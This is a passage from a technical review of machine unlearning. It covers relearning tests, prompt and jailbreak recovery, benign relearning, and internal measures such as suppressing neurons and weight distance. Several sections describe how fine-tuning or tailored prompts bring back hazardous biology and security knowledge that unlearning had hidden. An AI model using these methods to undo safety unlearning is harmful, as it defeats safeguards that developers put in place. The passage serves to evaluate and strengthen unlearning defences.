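If fine-tuning can bring out behaviour that a model already contains, it can also help check whether unlearning removed an ability. A relearning test fine-tunes the unlearned model briefly and measures how much of the lost ability returns. For example, the alarm that seemed to have lost its response to smoke would pass any test of its outputs, but retraining one weight brings the response back.

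### The procedure and its control

A tester who wants to run a relearning test has to take five steps:

1. Choose the fine-tuning data. These can be part of the forget set (the data the model should forget), related material, or unrelated text.
2. Fix the learning rate and the number of training steps in advance, because almost any model can learn the ability from nothing with enough training on the right data.
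3. Set aside test questions about the forget set that the fine-tuning data don't answer.
4. Fine-tune the unlearned model, and give exactly the same training to a comparison model that never saw the forget set.
5. Test both models on the held-out questions before and after, and test their general ability too.

Write $M_U$ for the unlearned model, $M_R$ for the comparison model, $T(M, B)$ for the result of fine-tuning model $M$ on data $B$, and $\text{Acc}_H$ for accuracy on the held-out questions. The quantity of interest is the excess recovery,

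$$E = \text{Acc}_H(T(M_U, B)) - \text{Acc}_H(T(M_R, B)).$$

Suppose fine-tuning raises the unlearned model's accuracy from 25% to 60%. If the comparison model also goes from 25% to 60%, the fine-tuning data taught both models the answers, and there is no evidence from this test that unlearning left anything behind. If the comparison model reaches only 30%, the other 30 points came from something that unlearning left behind. The unlearned model's recovery is the same in both cases, so it is hard to interpret without the comparison. A positive $E$ is stronger evidence than a zero, because even after a zero result, other data or longer training might still bring the ability back.

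In *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) define the goal of unlearning as matching the outputs of a model retrained without the forget set. The relearning test is stricter because the two models must also match after further training. A model that still holds the knowledge but doesn't express it can produce matching outputs and then fail the relearning test. Ren and colleagues distinguish methods that try to remove knowledge from methods that only try to suppress it. They suggest that data-protection law may require removal, while suppression may be enough for a filter for harmful answers.

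Retraining a large language model from scratch costs too much for most researchers, so many relearning studies have no retrained model to compare against. The clearest results come from networks small enough to retrain.

### Image classifiers with a retrained control

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-18 classifiers on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, then tried to make them unlearn 500 of those images, a tenth of the airplane class. They chose atypical airplanes, the ones hardest for networks to classify without training on them. A network retrained without these images classified just under half of them correctly.

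Several unlearning methods reduced the original network's accuracy on the forgotten airplanes to about the same level, so they looked successful. The researchers then fine-tuned the networks for ten passes through the retain set (the 49,500 images not chosen for forgetting). For some methods, accuracy on these airplanes rose from about 50% to nearly 100%. The retrained network stayed at about 50% after the same fine-tuning, so $E$ was about 50 points. This means the recovered answers came from information still in the unlearned networks' weights, not from the fine-tuning data.

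Random relabelling, SCRUB and Circuit Breakers were among the methods that failed in this way. Random relabelling trains the network on the forgotten images with random labels. SCRUB pushes the network's outputs on those images away from the original outputs, and Circuit Breakers does the same with internal activity. Other methods resisted relearning better, especially those that moved the weights further from their original values, but the most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images. TAR, a method designed to resist fine-tuning, added no protection here.

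The result depends on using atypical images. A network trained on thousands of other airplanes will recognise an ordinary photograph of an airliner whether or not that photograph was in its training data. When Siddiqui and colleagues used typical airplanes as the forget set, the retrained network classified nearly all of them correctly and the unlearned networks behaved similarly, so accuracy could not distinguish them. An atypical airplane looks less like the others, so a network that classifies it correctly is more likely to have memorised its label.

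Randomly chosen images gave almost the same result as typical ones, because most images are typical. A tester who picked the forget set at random could therefore approve a method that leaves a lot of information behind. Similarly, held-out questions for language models are useful only if a model that never saw the forget set would get many of them wrong.

The comparison also matters when the fine-tuning data include some forgotten images. Adding up to 100 of the atypical airplanes made the retrained network slightly better at classifying the rest, which is ordinary learning. The retrained network did not improve when the forget set contained atypical images from all ten classes, presumably because training on an odd-looking frog does little to help it recognize an odd-looking truck.

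Recovery was weaker when the researchers replaced the retain set with test images the network had never trained on, particularly when they added few or no forgotten images. So some of the recovery comes from retraining on the original training data. The main findings also held for a larger network and two other image datasets.

Lowering the precision of the weights can restore forgotten knowledge in language models, but it did not do so here. Accuracy on the forget set hardly changed until the precision fell to about 8 bits, when the networks collapsed. Many of the collapsed networks then scored 100% on the forgotten airplanes because they labelled every image an airplane. If a forget set contains only one class, a high score can therefore be meaningless unless the tester also checks images from other classes.

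### Five ways to recover one language model

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, compared several recovery methods on one unlearned language model. They applied 100 deletion requests in a row to Yi-6B using gradient ascent, which fine-tunes a model to raise its loss on the forget set. This set contained scientific abstracts and computer code, and the model's accuracy on it fell from 78.90% to zero.

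| Attempt to recover the forgotten text | Accuracy on the forget set (%) |
|---|---|
| none | 0.00 |
| storing the weights at 4-bit precision | 0.00 |
| five examples from the forget set in the prompt | 0.01 |
| paraphrased prompts | 0.03 |
| a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat restrictions) | 0.03 |
| relearning | 78.21 |

The failure of the first four methods is poor evidence that the text was deleted, although a tester who tried only those methods would conclude that it was gone. The model had probably lost the ability to do anything else either. At a slightly lower learning rate, the same procedure cut accuracy on the retain set from 65.5% to 6.2% and accuracy on school mathematics problems from 39.6% to zero.

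The relearning figure also has a weakness, because the standard relearning data in this study are the forget set itself and the model could have learned the text again from scratch. A second experiment varied the source and amount of fine-tuning data, with amounts given as percentages of the forget set's size.

| Amount of data | From the forget set | From the retain set | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
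| 10% | 67.28 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 30% | 75.77 | 11.24 | 6.48 |
| 60% | 77.13 | 45.24 | 38.83 |
| 100% | 79.20 | 75.86 | 65.66 |

The last two columns are more informative because their data contain none of the forgotten text. Fine-tuning on even unrelated data brought accuracy back to 65.66%, so it must have restored something the model already had.

The experiment shows that the collapse was reversible, but not how much knowledge specific to the forget set survived. A model that had never seen these abstracts and programs would still predict much of their text, because it would know English and common programming languages. Xu and colleagues have no model retrained without the forget set to show how much. If such a model scored 76%, the recovery with retain data would reflect only a general ability to predict text. If it scored 50%, about 26 points would come from the forget set.

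The collapse was not always reversible. The table shows results for gradient ascent at three learning rates, again with 100 requests and relearning on the forget set.

| Learning rate | Forget set, unlearned (%) | Forget set, relearned | Retain set, unlearned | Retain set, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8 | 80.8 | 14.4 | 65.2 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1 | 80.0 | 6.2 | 65.0 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.8 |

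All three models appear to have forgotten, and only relearning distinguishes the third from the other two. But the third had also permanently lost nearly everything else, so it is useless as an example of unlearning.

Developers want unlearning to be permanent and to affect only its target. Xu and colleagues report a case that may meet the first goal but not the second, using a method that changes only the most influential weights. Unlearning lowered accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to 27.8%, and relearning on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5%. They call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible", and they are right to be cautious, because they fine-tuned on data from outside the forget set, which led to slower recovery in their own comparison. The model also lost 14 points on the retain set.

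### Recovery by changing the prompt

*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, September 2025) tested six unlearning methods on three models. The forget sets covered BBC news articles, the Harry Potter books and multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. Prompts alone recovered many of the forgotten answers.

They began by finding the words in each question that the original model relied on. If $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer and $\text{LP}$ the average log-probability the model gives to the answer's tokens, the contribution of word $x_i$ is

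$$C(x_i, y) = \text{LP}(x, y) - \text{LP}(x \setminus x_i, y),$$

where $x \setminus x_i$ is the question without that word. This is an ablation of the prompt instead of the model. They then added a short instruction to the question, asking the unlearned model to focus on some of the words with the largest contributions. In one case, telling the model to focus on "How" and "Northern" was enough to bring back the right answer.

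Averaged over the six methods, this recovered 51.2% of the forgotten answers about news, 30.7% about Harry Potter and 54.4% about biology. Sampling many answers to the original question recovered 33.8%, 15.3% and 31.3%.

Since the weights don't change, fine-tuning can't have taught the model the answers. But the model still gets outside help, because the keywords come from the original model, which knew the answer. The researchers also tried different subsets of keywords for each question. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random each time has a 58% chance of being right at least once in three attempts ($1 - 0.75^3$). If one correct answer across several subsets counts as a recovery, the biology figure could be mostly luck. The news result is more convincing, because the model has to produce a name or number itself. Running the same prompts on a model that never saw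 the articles would show how many answers are guessable.

The two studies got opposite results but are compatible. Zhang and colleagues chose settings that preserved each model's other abilities, so their models could still follow instructions. The model that Xu and colleagues attacked with prompts had collapsed. Zhang and colleagues also tailored the wording to each question, whereas the jailbreak on Yi-6B used one fixed prefix. Prompts can therefore reveal knowledge in a working model, but their failure on a collapsed model is not evidence that the knowledge was removed.

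### Why unrelated data can restore forgotten answers

Fine-tuning on apparently harmless data that don't contain the forgotten answers can still bring those answers back, which researchers call benign relearning. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue that similar sentence structure matters more than a shared topic. An earlier benchmark called BLUR had seemed to support the topic explanation.

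They used TOFU, a collection of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on all of it and then made it forget ten of the authors. The test questions asked for an author's full name, given details such as a birthplace and date of birth. They compared two sets of fine-tuning data:

- The topical set asked other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where a named author was born.
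- The structural set asked for full names in the same form as the test questions, but about other authors.

To measure similarity of form, they counted the single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into another, divided that count by the length of the longer sentence, and subtracted the result from 1, so identical sentences score 1. The structural set scored 0.45 against the test questions, and the topical set scored 0.23.

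The structural set restored more names than the topical set with all three unlearning methods tested. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, a few updates on the structural set brought names back, while the topical set restored none, even though only the topical set contains the forgotten names. Because the structural set doesn't contain them, this result also makes up for the lack of a retrained model. The names belong to fictional authors, so a model that had never seen the forget set would have almost no chance of producing the full name "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" from a birthplace and a date.

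The explanation lies in what unlearning suppressed. An answer such as "The full name of the author is…" has a template, which is the same for every author, and a keyword, which is the name. Yoon and colleagues compared the model's average loss on the two:

$$\text{loss ratio} = \frac{L_{\text{template}}}{L_{\text{keyword}}}.$$

The ratio rose steadily during unlearning, so the model was getting worse at the template faster than at the name. Suppose unlearning raises the loss on the template to 8 and on the name to 2. The model then can't begin the answer, although it could still complete it if given the template. Fine-tuning on other authors restores the template, and the model can then produce the name again.

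They tested this by rewording the forget questions in many ways before unlearning, so no single template could absorb most of the change. The loss ratio settled near 1. After 50 steps of unlearning on the reworded questions, the structural set no longer restored any names. The model also kept more of its knowledge about the other authors, scoring 0.31 on average instead of 0.16. A developer who unlearns from questions that all share one form is therefore likely to hide the answers without removing them.

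BLUR's opposite conclusion seems to come partly from unequal amounts of training. It fine-tuned for one pass through each data set, so larger sets gave the model more updates. When Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of steps and recorded the best score during training, most of the advantage of on-topic data disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored about as much as passages about Harry Potter. Taking the best score is reasonable when testing for the worst case, but it favours chance fluctuations, so a comparison model should be scored the same way.

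Structure is a weaker explanation for the filler text results than for the invented authors results. On the Harry Potter test, all three data sets had similarity scores between 0.18 and 0.19, which is consistent with their similar effects but is weak evidence that structure caused them. Further training of any kind may cause some of the recovery. Structure would help explain an earlier result that Yoon and colleagues cite, in which fine-tuning on subjects such as chemistry undid the unlearning of business questions from MMLU, because the exam questions have the same layout across subjects.

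These findings mean that fine-tuning data is hard to screen. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model could block text about the forgotten people, but this filter would miss the structural set, which contains no text about them.

### Ruined models that pass as robust

A model can also resist relearning because unlearning has damaged it too badly to learn much from a short test. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) used 12 unlearning methods to try to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security from Llama 3.1 8B. They gave 11 of the resulting models the same relearning test, five passes through 50 documents from the forget set. The table gives accuracy on four-option questions, where guessing would score 25%. RMU, Adaptive RMU and RSV all disrupt the model's internal activity on hazardous text.

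| Unlearning method | Hazardous questions, unlearned (%) | Hazardous questions, relearned | General questions, unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 57.0 | | 65.7 |
| RSV | 57.3 | 57.1 | 65.7 |
| RMU | 29.4 | 56.8 | 64.7 |
| Adaptive RMU | 26.3 | 56.5 | 61.4 |
| gradient ascent | 25.7 | 25.7 | 26.8 |

Gradient ascent gives the best result on the hazardous questions, where the score falls to the level of guessing and stays there. But the model also guesses on general questions, so it has lost far more than its hazardous knowledge. The RSV model shows no recovery either, because it never forgot anything. Reporting only the size of the recovery would give both methods a score of about zero and make Adaptive RMU, which recovered 30 points, look the worst.

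This study has no retrained model, but two results suggest that RMU's recovery comes from old knowledge. The relearned model ended almost exactly at its original score, and there is no particular reason to expect new learning to stop there. Training on the same documents also changed the RSV model's score by only 0.2 points, so a model that still works seems to learn little from them. This is a partial control at best, because a model that already knows the material has less to learn from it.

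A model ruined by unlearning may still contain the knowledge it was meant to forget. When Ataee and Triantafillou used gradient ascent on another model, Zephyr 7B, it also did no better than guessing on both hazardous and general questions. The same short relearning test then restored 16.5 points on the hazardous questions. Yi-6B recovered even more, but with much more fine-tuning data. If a ruined model fails to recover, that shows only that this amount of training was too little to repair it.

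TRIAGE itself is a way to detect such damage from inside the model. For each weight, it averages the squared gradient of the loss over a set of texts, which indicates how sensitive the loss is to that weight. If $F$ lists these values before unlearning and $F'$ afterwards, the shift is

$$\frac{\lVert F - F' \rVert}{\lVert F \rVert} \times 100\%.$$

It computes the shift separately on the forget set, on closely related material the model should keep, and on Wikipedia text. On Wikipedia text, the shift was 11% to 15% for the three ruined models in the relearning test and at most 2.2% for the five that had forgotten without collapsing. The estimate for gradient ascent is very uncertain, at 15% plus or minus 16. An ordinary exam separated the two groups just as well in this experiment. The ruined models scored 24% to 27% on general questions, and the others scored 61% to 65%.

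Testing on general questions can still fail to detect damage to knowledge close to the target. Adaptive RMU lowered the model's score on general questions by only about 4 points, but its score on permitted biology questions fell from 77.5% to 47.5%. Relearning with a small amount of hazardous text brought that score back to 77.5%. The method had suppressed related knowledge along with the target, and relearning restored all of it. The scores are based on few questions, but the fall is too large to dismiss as noise.

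### Distillation and filtered training data

Two other approaches are meant to leave none of the unlearned knowledge in the weights. In distillation, a new model (the student) learns to imitate the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* starts with a teacher that has already undergone unlearning and a student with random weights.

In the alarm network, for example, several units still respond to smoke after unlearning, but the output doesn't. Training a student on those outputs doesn't favor developing a path from the smoke sensor to the alarm. Some of the student's units may respond to smoke because of their random initial weights, but training hasn't tuned them for the task, so the student would have to learn most of the task from scratch.

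*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) tested unlearning of Korean in one experiment and of multiplication and division in another. Models that underwent ordinary unlearning quickly regained the ability when fine-tuned. Students distilled from these models also behaved as if they had forgotten, but they relearned substantially more slowly. The study uses fully retrained models as the standard of comparison, which makes its relearning curves more informative than a recovery figure alone.

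A distilled student may relearn an ability more slowly than its unlearned teacher but still faster than a model that never had it. Distillation removes information that the teacher's outputs don't reveal at all, but it can preserve information that they partly reveal. For example, if unlearning makes a teacher answer multiplication problems wrongly but leaves the right answer as its second choice, a student trained to match the teacher's full set of probabilities can learn that ranking. Distillation also requires training a new model, which is expensive for a developer who chose unlearning to avoid retraining.

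Developers can instead keep unwanted material out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes this as a tamper-resistant safeguard for models with downloadable weights. A model trained on perfectly filtered data would be the comparison model $M_R$ itself. It would have no forgotten knowledge to recover, so any ability that appeared during fine-tuning would come from the new data or from combining that data with permitted knowledge.

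Real filters make mistakes. If a filter lets some hazardous documents through, the model may learn from them, and a relearning test could bring that knowledge out. A filter that removes too much would also take away permitted knowledge, much as Adaptive RMU suppressed ordinary biology. Even a perfect filter can't stop someone who has the missing documents from fine-tuning the model on them, but it can make the task harder because they have to teach the material from scratch. After ordinary unlearning, a few dozen documents may be enough to restore the knowledge, as they were after targeted pruning.

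## What unlearning changes inside the model

A relearning test shows whether a lost ability comes back, but not what unlearning did to the parts that carried it. In the alarm network, for example, two different edits stop the output from responding to smoke. The unit $k_1$ carries the smoke signal to the output, and the spare unit $h_1$ responds to smoke but has an outgoing weight of zero. The first edit changes that weight to −1, which makes $h_1$ subtract exactly what $k_1$ adds. The second sets the incoming weights of $h_1$, $h_3$ and $h_4$ to zero, so that no unit responds to smoke. The two edited networks give the same output on every input, but ablating $h_1$ restores the smoke response in the first network, while no ablation can restore it in the second.

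### Neurons that suppress an answer

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for hidden knowledge of this kind in language models. They scored each neuron $i$ by its activation times a gradient:

$$A_i(x, y) = h_i \, \frac{\partial P(y \mid x)}{\partial h_i},$$

where $h_i$ is the neuron's activation on one token of the question $x$, and $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to the right answer $y$. This is a first-order score like SNIP, but for activations instead of weights and with the sign kept. A positive score means that the neuron makes the right answer more likely.

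They computed the scores before and after unlearning and averaged two changes over the forget set:

$$D_i^{+} = \overline{\max_k A_i^{\text{before}} - \max_k A_i^{\text{after}}}, \qquad D_i^{-} = \overline{\min_k A_i^{\text{before}} - \min_k A_i^{\text{after}}},$$

where $k$ runs over the tokens. $D_i^{+}$ is the fall in the neuron's positive influence, and $D_i^{-}$ is the rise in its negative influence. If unlearning erases knowledge, the first should be large. If unlearning hides knowledge, the second should be. In the alarm network, changing the outgoing weight of $h_1$ to −1 gives $D^{-} = 1$ for $h_1$ and $D^{+} = 0$ for $k_1$.

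Yang and colleagues applied several common unlearning methods to Llama 3.2 3B and added up the largest changes in neurons' influence. For most methods, negative influence rose by much more than positive influence fell. They conclude that these methods leave the neurons that hold the knowledge in place and create "spurious unlearning neurons" that suppress the answer. The suppressing neurons appeared mainly in the parts of attention heads that determine which tokens to attend to.

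The scores may exaggerate this pattern, because the same neuron gets a larger score when the model is less certain. If $z$ is the logit of the right answer, then $\partial P / \partial z = P(1-P)$, which is 0.0099 when $P$ is 0.99 and 0.25 when $P$ is 0.5. If unlearning makes the model that much less confident, a neuron with an unchanged effect on $z$ gets a score about 25 times as large. A neuron that already opposed the answer would then look like a new suppressor, and a real fall in another neuron's positive influence could go unnoticed. Positive scores also rose after unlearning with gradient difference, a common method. Yang and colleagues attribute this to competition between neurons, but falling confidence could produce the same result. Using the gradient of $z$ instead of $P$ would help separate the two explanations.

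A fall in positive influence doesn't prove erasure either. Setting the outgoing weight of $k_1$ to zero would register as complete erasure on these scores, although retraining that one weight restores the smoke response.

### Reading the SSIUU results against chance

Yang and colleagues' own method, SSIUU, adds a penalty to the unlearning loss $L$:

$$L + \lambda \sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}^-} \sum_{(x,y)} \left(A_i^{t-1} - A_i^{t}\right)^2,$$

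where $t$ is the training step, $\mathcal{I}^-$ contains the parts with negative influence, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training then has to lower the probability of the answer without strengthening the parts that oppose it. To save computation, SSIUU scores individual weights instead of neurons. Its unlearning loss comes from gradient difference, which raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set.

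The table gives the percentage of forgotten questions that Llama 3.2 3B answered correctly. The questions are about celebrities and have three options each. NPO, or negative preference optimisation, trains the model to treat the forgotten answers as bad responses.

| Method | Before retraining | After retraining on 10% of the forget set | After retraining on unrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 68.42 | 16.71 |
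| Gradient difference | 0 | 48.13 | 33.33 |
| NPO | 0 | 18.33 | 18.62 |
| SSIUU | 0 | 14.81 | 13.33 |

The scores of zero are below the 33.3% expected from guessing because of how Yang and colleagues selected the questions. They stopped unlearning when accuracy on the forget set had fallen to a third, then left out the questions the model still answered correctly. A model that knew nothing and guessed would also score zero after the same selection.

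If retraining made that model guess again at random, its score would rise to about 33%. Gradient difference's score of 33.33% after training on unrelated data is therefore not evidence that the model recovered knowledge. SSIUU's scores of 14.81% and 13.33% are well below chance. Either the model still avoids the right answers, or retraining left most of its old wrong guesses unchanged. A comparison model that never had the knowledge would help distinguish these explanations, but the experiment doesn't include one.

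The 48.13% is above chance, but it is only modest evidence of recovery. The test uses just 20 to 30 of the forget set's roughly 33 questions, and the score is the highest reached during retraining at any of three learning rates. Gradient ascent's 68.42% is much harder to explain by luck. NPO scored almost as low as SSIUU, although NPO has no penalty on suppressing neurons.

Results on TOFU, a collection of questions about invented authors, are easier to interpret. The score measures how many of the right answer's words appear in order in the model's answer, and mismatched answers score 19.7 on average. Retraining on 10% of the forget set raised the score from 19.3 to 45.4 for gradient difference and from 17.8 to 31.8 for SSIUU. The recovery was therefore about half as large with SSIUU. After retraining on unrelated data, both scored about 21.

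A score below chance can also reveal knowledge. Yang and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to its intermediate activity, to see whether each layer favoured the right answer over a wrong one. After unlearning with gradient difference, layers 18 to 27 favoured the right answer only about 20% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reversing those choices would give about 80%, so the layers still contain information about the answer. But some of this information may be new, because unlearning trains the model on the right answers to make them less likely.

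*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) also found that gradient ascent and NPO overshoot. On TOFU, their outputs differed from those of a model retrained without the forgotten data by a KL divergence of 0.7 to 1.2. The divergence was about 0.1 for methods designed to restore the behaviour the model would have had without those data.

Yang and colleagues did not ablate the suppressing neurons. If those neurons hide the answers, removing them from an unlearned model should bring the answers back, while removing the same number of random neurons should not. SSIUU is a less direct test because its penalty can change many other things during training.

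*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) partly exposed a suppressed feature in a small artificial network by restoring one bias from a saved copy of the original network. A bias can hide a feature by keeping an output at zero. Suppose a ReLU output receives a sum of 3 when a feature is present and 1 when it is absent. Adding a bias of −5 makes the output zero in both cases, and removing that bias restores the difference. A model can therefore hide information without any suppressing neurons. The restoration didn't work when the network's internal representation could also change during unlearning, and the study doesn't establish that language models behave the same way.

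### Distance from the original weights

Siddiqui and colleagues looked at the weights instead of the neurons' influence, for a property that would predict which of their image classifiers recovered the forgotten airplanes. One candidate was the distance between the original weights $\theta_0$ and the unlearned weights $\theta_U$:

$$\lVert \theta_U - \theta_0 \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (\theta_{U,i} - \theta_{0,i})^2}.$$

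The other was linear mode connectivity. They tested networks along the straight line between the two sets of weights,

$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_U, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

If accuracy stays high all the way along, the two networks are linearly connected. If it drops in between, a barrier separates them.

There was a barrier between the original network and one retrained without the forgotten images, but none between the original and the network unlearned with SCRUB, which recovered almost completely. Siddiqui and colleagues used this finding, and the greater resistance of methods that move the weights further, to design three methods:

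- Weight Distortion adds random noise to every weight, then fine-tunes the network on the retain set.
- Weight Dist Reg rewards the network for moving away from its original weights while it trains on the retain set.
- CBFT tries to create a barrier by raising the loss halfway between the original and current weights.

CBFT created a larger barrier than other methods but moved the weights relatively little, and on CIFAR-10 it resisted relearning less well than the other two. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that the distance the weights move predicts resistance to relearning more reliably than the size of the barrier does.

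The table shows how much test accuracy drops with Weight Distortion and with an older method that fine-tunes on the retain set while shrinking the weights. Relearning used only the retain set.

| Method | Passes through the data | Test images, unlearned (%) | Forgotten images, unlearned | Test images, relearned | Forgotten images, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking weights | 1 | 93.8 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 100.0 |
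| Shrinking weights | 100 | 88.2 | 41.8 | 92.8 | 66.1 |
| Weight Distortion | 1 | 84.5 | 43.5 | 90.1 | 61.1 |
| Weight Distortion | 100 | 86.0 | 45.8 | 89.6 | 58.6 |

The network in the first row has barely changed. Weight Distortion's test accuracy is about 8 points lower than that network's, or 4 points lower after relearning. On a set of larger photographs, Weight Distortion and Weight Dist Reg had test accuracies about 4 points below the retrained network's. After relearning, they still classified 79% and 74% of the forgotten images correctly, compared with 64% for the retrained network and 93% for SCRUB. In a larger classifier, Weight Dist Reg became vulnerable when the researchers kept the settings from the smaller one.

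Distance from the original weights can't by itself cause resistance to fine-tuning. Suppose someone shuffles the neurons within each layer and moves their connections with them. The new network computes the same function and responds to fine-tuning the same way, but its weights are far from the original ones. A network halfway between the two would mix unrelated neurons and probably work badly. Both the distance and the poor performance at the midpoint would therefore predict resistance, even though the network's knowledge is unchanged. Weight Distortion may work because the noise damages stored information and fine-tuning then rebuilds only what the retain set needs.

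### Which weights move

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) tested the distance account on language models in *Distance Is Not Enough*. Among 30 unlearned models that still worked, the rank correlation between distance and recovery on TOFU was only −0.36. There was no barrier for 42 models, so connectivity couldn't rank them.

They also added random noise to Qwen2.5 14B until its weights were almost as far from the originals as those of a model they had unlearned successfully. Its accuracy on hazardous computer security questions fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%, compared with 42.9% for the unlearned model. This shows that distance from the original weights is not evidence of forgetting, but it doesn't test Weight Distortion, which fine-tunes the model after adding noise.

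Chen and colleagues argue that the important question is which weights unlearning changes. Just as fine-tuning on clean images can't change a silent backdoor neuron, fine-tuning on the retain set can't change a weight $w_{ij}$ whose input $x_j$ is silent there, so whatever unlearning did to that weight remains. Their score, FRAG, compares the squared changes $C_{ij} = (\Delta w_{ij})^2$ with two importance scores:

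$$F_{ij} = |w_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^{\text{forget}}}{x_j^{\text{retain}}}, \qquad R_{ij} = |w_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^{\text{retain}}}{x_j^{\text{forget}}}, \qquad \text{FRAG} = \cos(F, C) - \cos(R, C).$$

Here $x_j^{\text{forget}}$ and $x_j^{\text{retain}}$ are the sizes of the input on the forget and retain sets, and the cosine measures how closely two patterns match. A high score means unlearning mainly changed weights used more on the forget set.

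FRAG's rank correlation with recovery was −0.78. When they left out models made with their own pruning method, which uses the same principle as FRAG, the correlation was −0.74 for FRAG and −0.10 for distance from the original weights. They also compared their method with an older pruning method at almost equal distances (89 and 86). They measured recovery as the rise in extraction strength, which is higher when the model needs less of an answer to complete the rest. Extraction strength rose by 0.079 with their method and 0.173 with the older one. Their model was also somewhat less useful on other questions (0.48 against 0.54), but the result is good evidence that something other than distance matters.

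### Dominant and minor directions

In May 2026, Xiao, Xu and colleagues offered an explanation based on the model's internal activity in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which activity varies most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first few directions accounted for most of the variation. They called these directions dominant and the rest minor.

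Write $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ for the activity in the original, unlearned and relearned models, and $v_k$ for direction $k$. The share of the change that relearning reverses in that direction is

$$\text{recovery}_k = \frac{\langle h_u - h_r, v_k \rangle}{\langle h_u - h_o, v_k \rangle}.$$

A value of 1 means the activity has returned to its original level, and 0 means the change from unlearning remains. Gradient ascent changed the dominant directions and left the minor ones almost untouched. Relearning often reversed over 90% of the change in the dominant directions, but much less of the change in the minor ones.

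Xiao and colleagues also derived an approximate formula for recovery after $T$ steps of relearning:

$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance in direction $k$ and $c$ is a constant. If $c\sigma_k^2T = 3$ for a dominant direction, relearning reverses 95% of the change. In a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it reverses only 3%. The derivation assumes that the model responds almost linearly to small changes in its weights, and that the relearning data have the same dominant directions as the forget set. It doesn't guarantee that a large amount of unrelated training would have the same effect.

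MCU removes the average activity and the dominant directions before computing the unlearning loss, so the loss acts mainly on minor directions. It was combined with two existing methods: MLP Breaking, which disrupts the outputs of the neuron layers, and CIR, which removes common directions from the gradients. The table gives accuracy on four-option questions about computer security. Relearning used 80% of the forget set, and the test used the other 20%, which shares little information with the relearning portion.

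| Method | Unlearned (%) | Relearned | General questions, unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| original model | 57.6 | | 65.1 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 61.8 |
| with MCU | 26.0 | 52.0 | 60.4 |
| with CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| with CIR and MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

MCU adds little by itself, and most of the improvement comes from CIR. Adding MCU to CIR cuts the recovery from 17.0 to 5.7 points, but this overstates the benefit. The model with only CIR started below chance (25%), so some of its rise may be a return to guessing. The two models' final scores differ by 5.6 points.

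To test whether the dominant directions matter, Xiao and colleagues removed the same number of middle-ranked or random directions instead. Accuracy after relearning was 36.9% with middle-ranked directions removed and 37.6% with random ones removed, compared with 31.6% for MCU, which removes the dominant ones. On biology questions, the corresponding figures were 29.3%, 29.7% and 26.4%.

This is a better causal test than a correlation, but it is flawed because MCU also removes the direction of the average activity, which the middle-ranked set leaves in place. Removing only the dominant directions, and not the average, hardly changed the security result (31.7%) but raised the biology result to 35.4%, which is worse than the 29.7% without MCU. The security results support the proposed explanation, while the biology results suggest that the average direction is important for another reason.

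### Whether the accounts agree

The three accounts can all be true of the same model. A small change to a few weights could create suppressing neurons while keeping the model's weights close to their original values. If those neurons acted on a dominant direction that is active in much ordinary text, later training on ordinary text could quickly weaken them.

Chen and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues describe similar mechanisms, in which further training mainly changes the parts of the model that the new data use strongly. Unlearning therefore lasts longer when it changes other parts. The noise and pruning results are harder to reconcile with the idea that any large change to the weights helps. Differences between the experiments may explain part of this conflict, because Siddiqui and colleagues removed individual images from small classifiers, while the other studies removed facts or hazardous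 knowledge from language models. Applying all the measures to one set of unlearned models would show whether the models with the strongest suppressors also stay close to their original weights and change mostly in dominant directions.

None of the accounts fully establishes why knowledge returns. SSIUU, the distance methods and MCU all reduce recovery, so the evidence is more than correlational, but a method can work for a reason other than the one that inspired it. Xiao and colleagues come closest to testing their proposed cause, though the average direction complicates that test.

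### Measuring hidden knowledge without relearning

In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) propose an internal measure of unlearning that needs no fine-tuning. They copy one layer's activity from the unlearned model into the original model as it predicts a forgotten answer. If the original model can still produce the answer from the copied activity, that activity contains the knowledge. As a control, they do the same with a model retrained without the forget set.

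Let $\Delta_l^{R}$ and $\Delta_l^{U}$ be the fall in the answer's log-probability after copying layer $l$ from the retrained and unlearned models. The Unlearning Depth Score for one answer is

$$\text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_l \Delta_l^{R} \cdot \text{clip}\!\left(\Delta_l^{U} / \Delta_l^{R},\, 0,\, 1\right)}{\sum_l \Delta_l^{R}},$$

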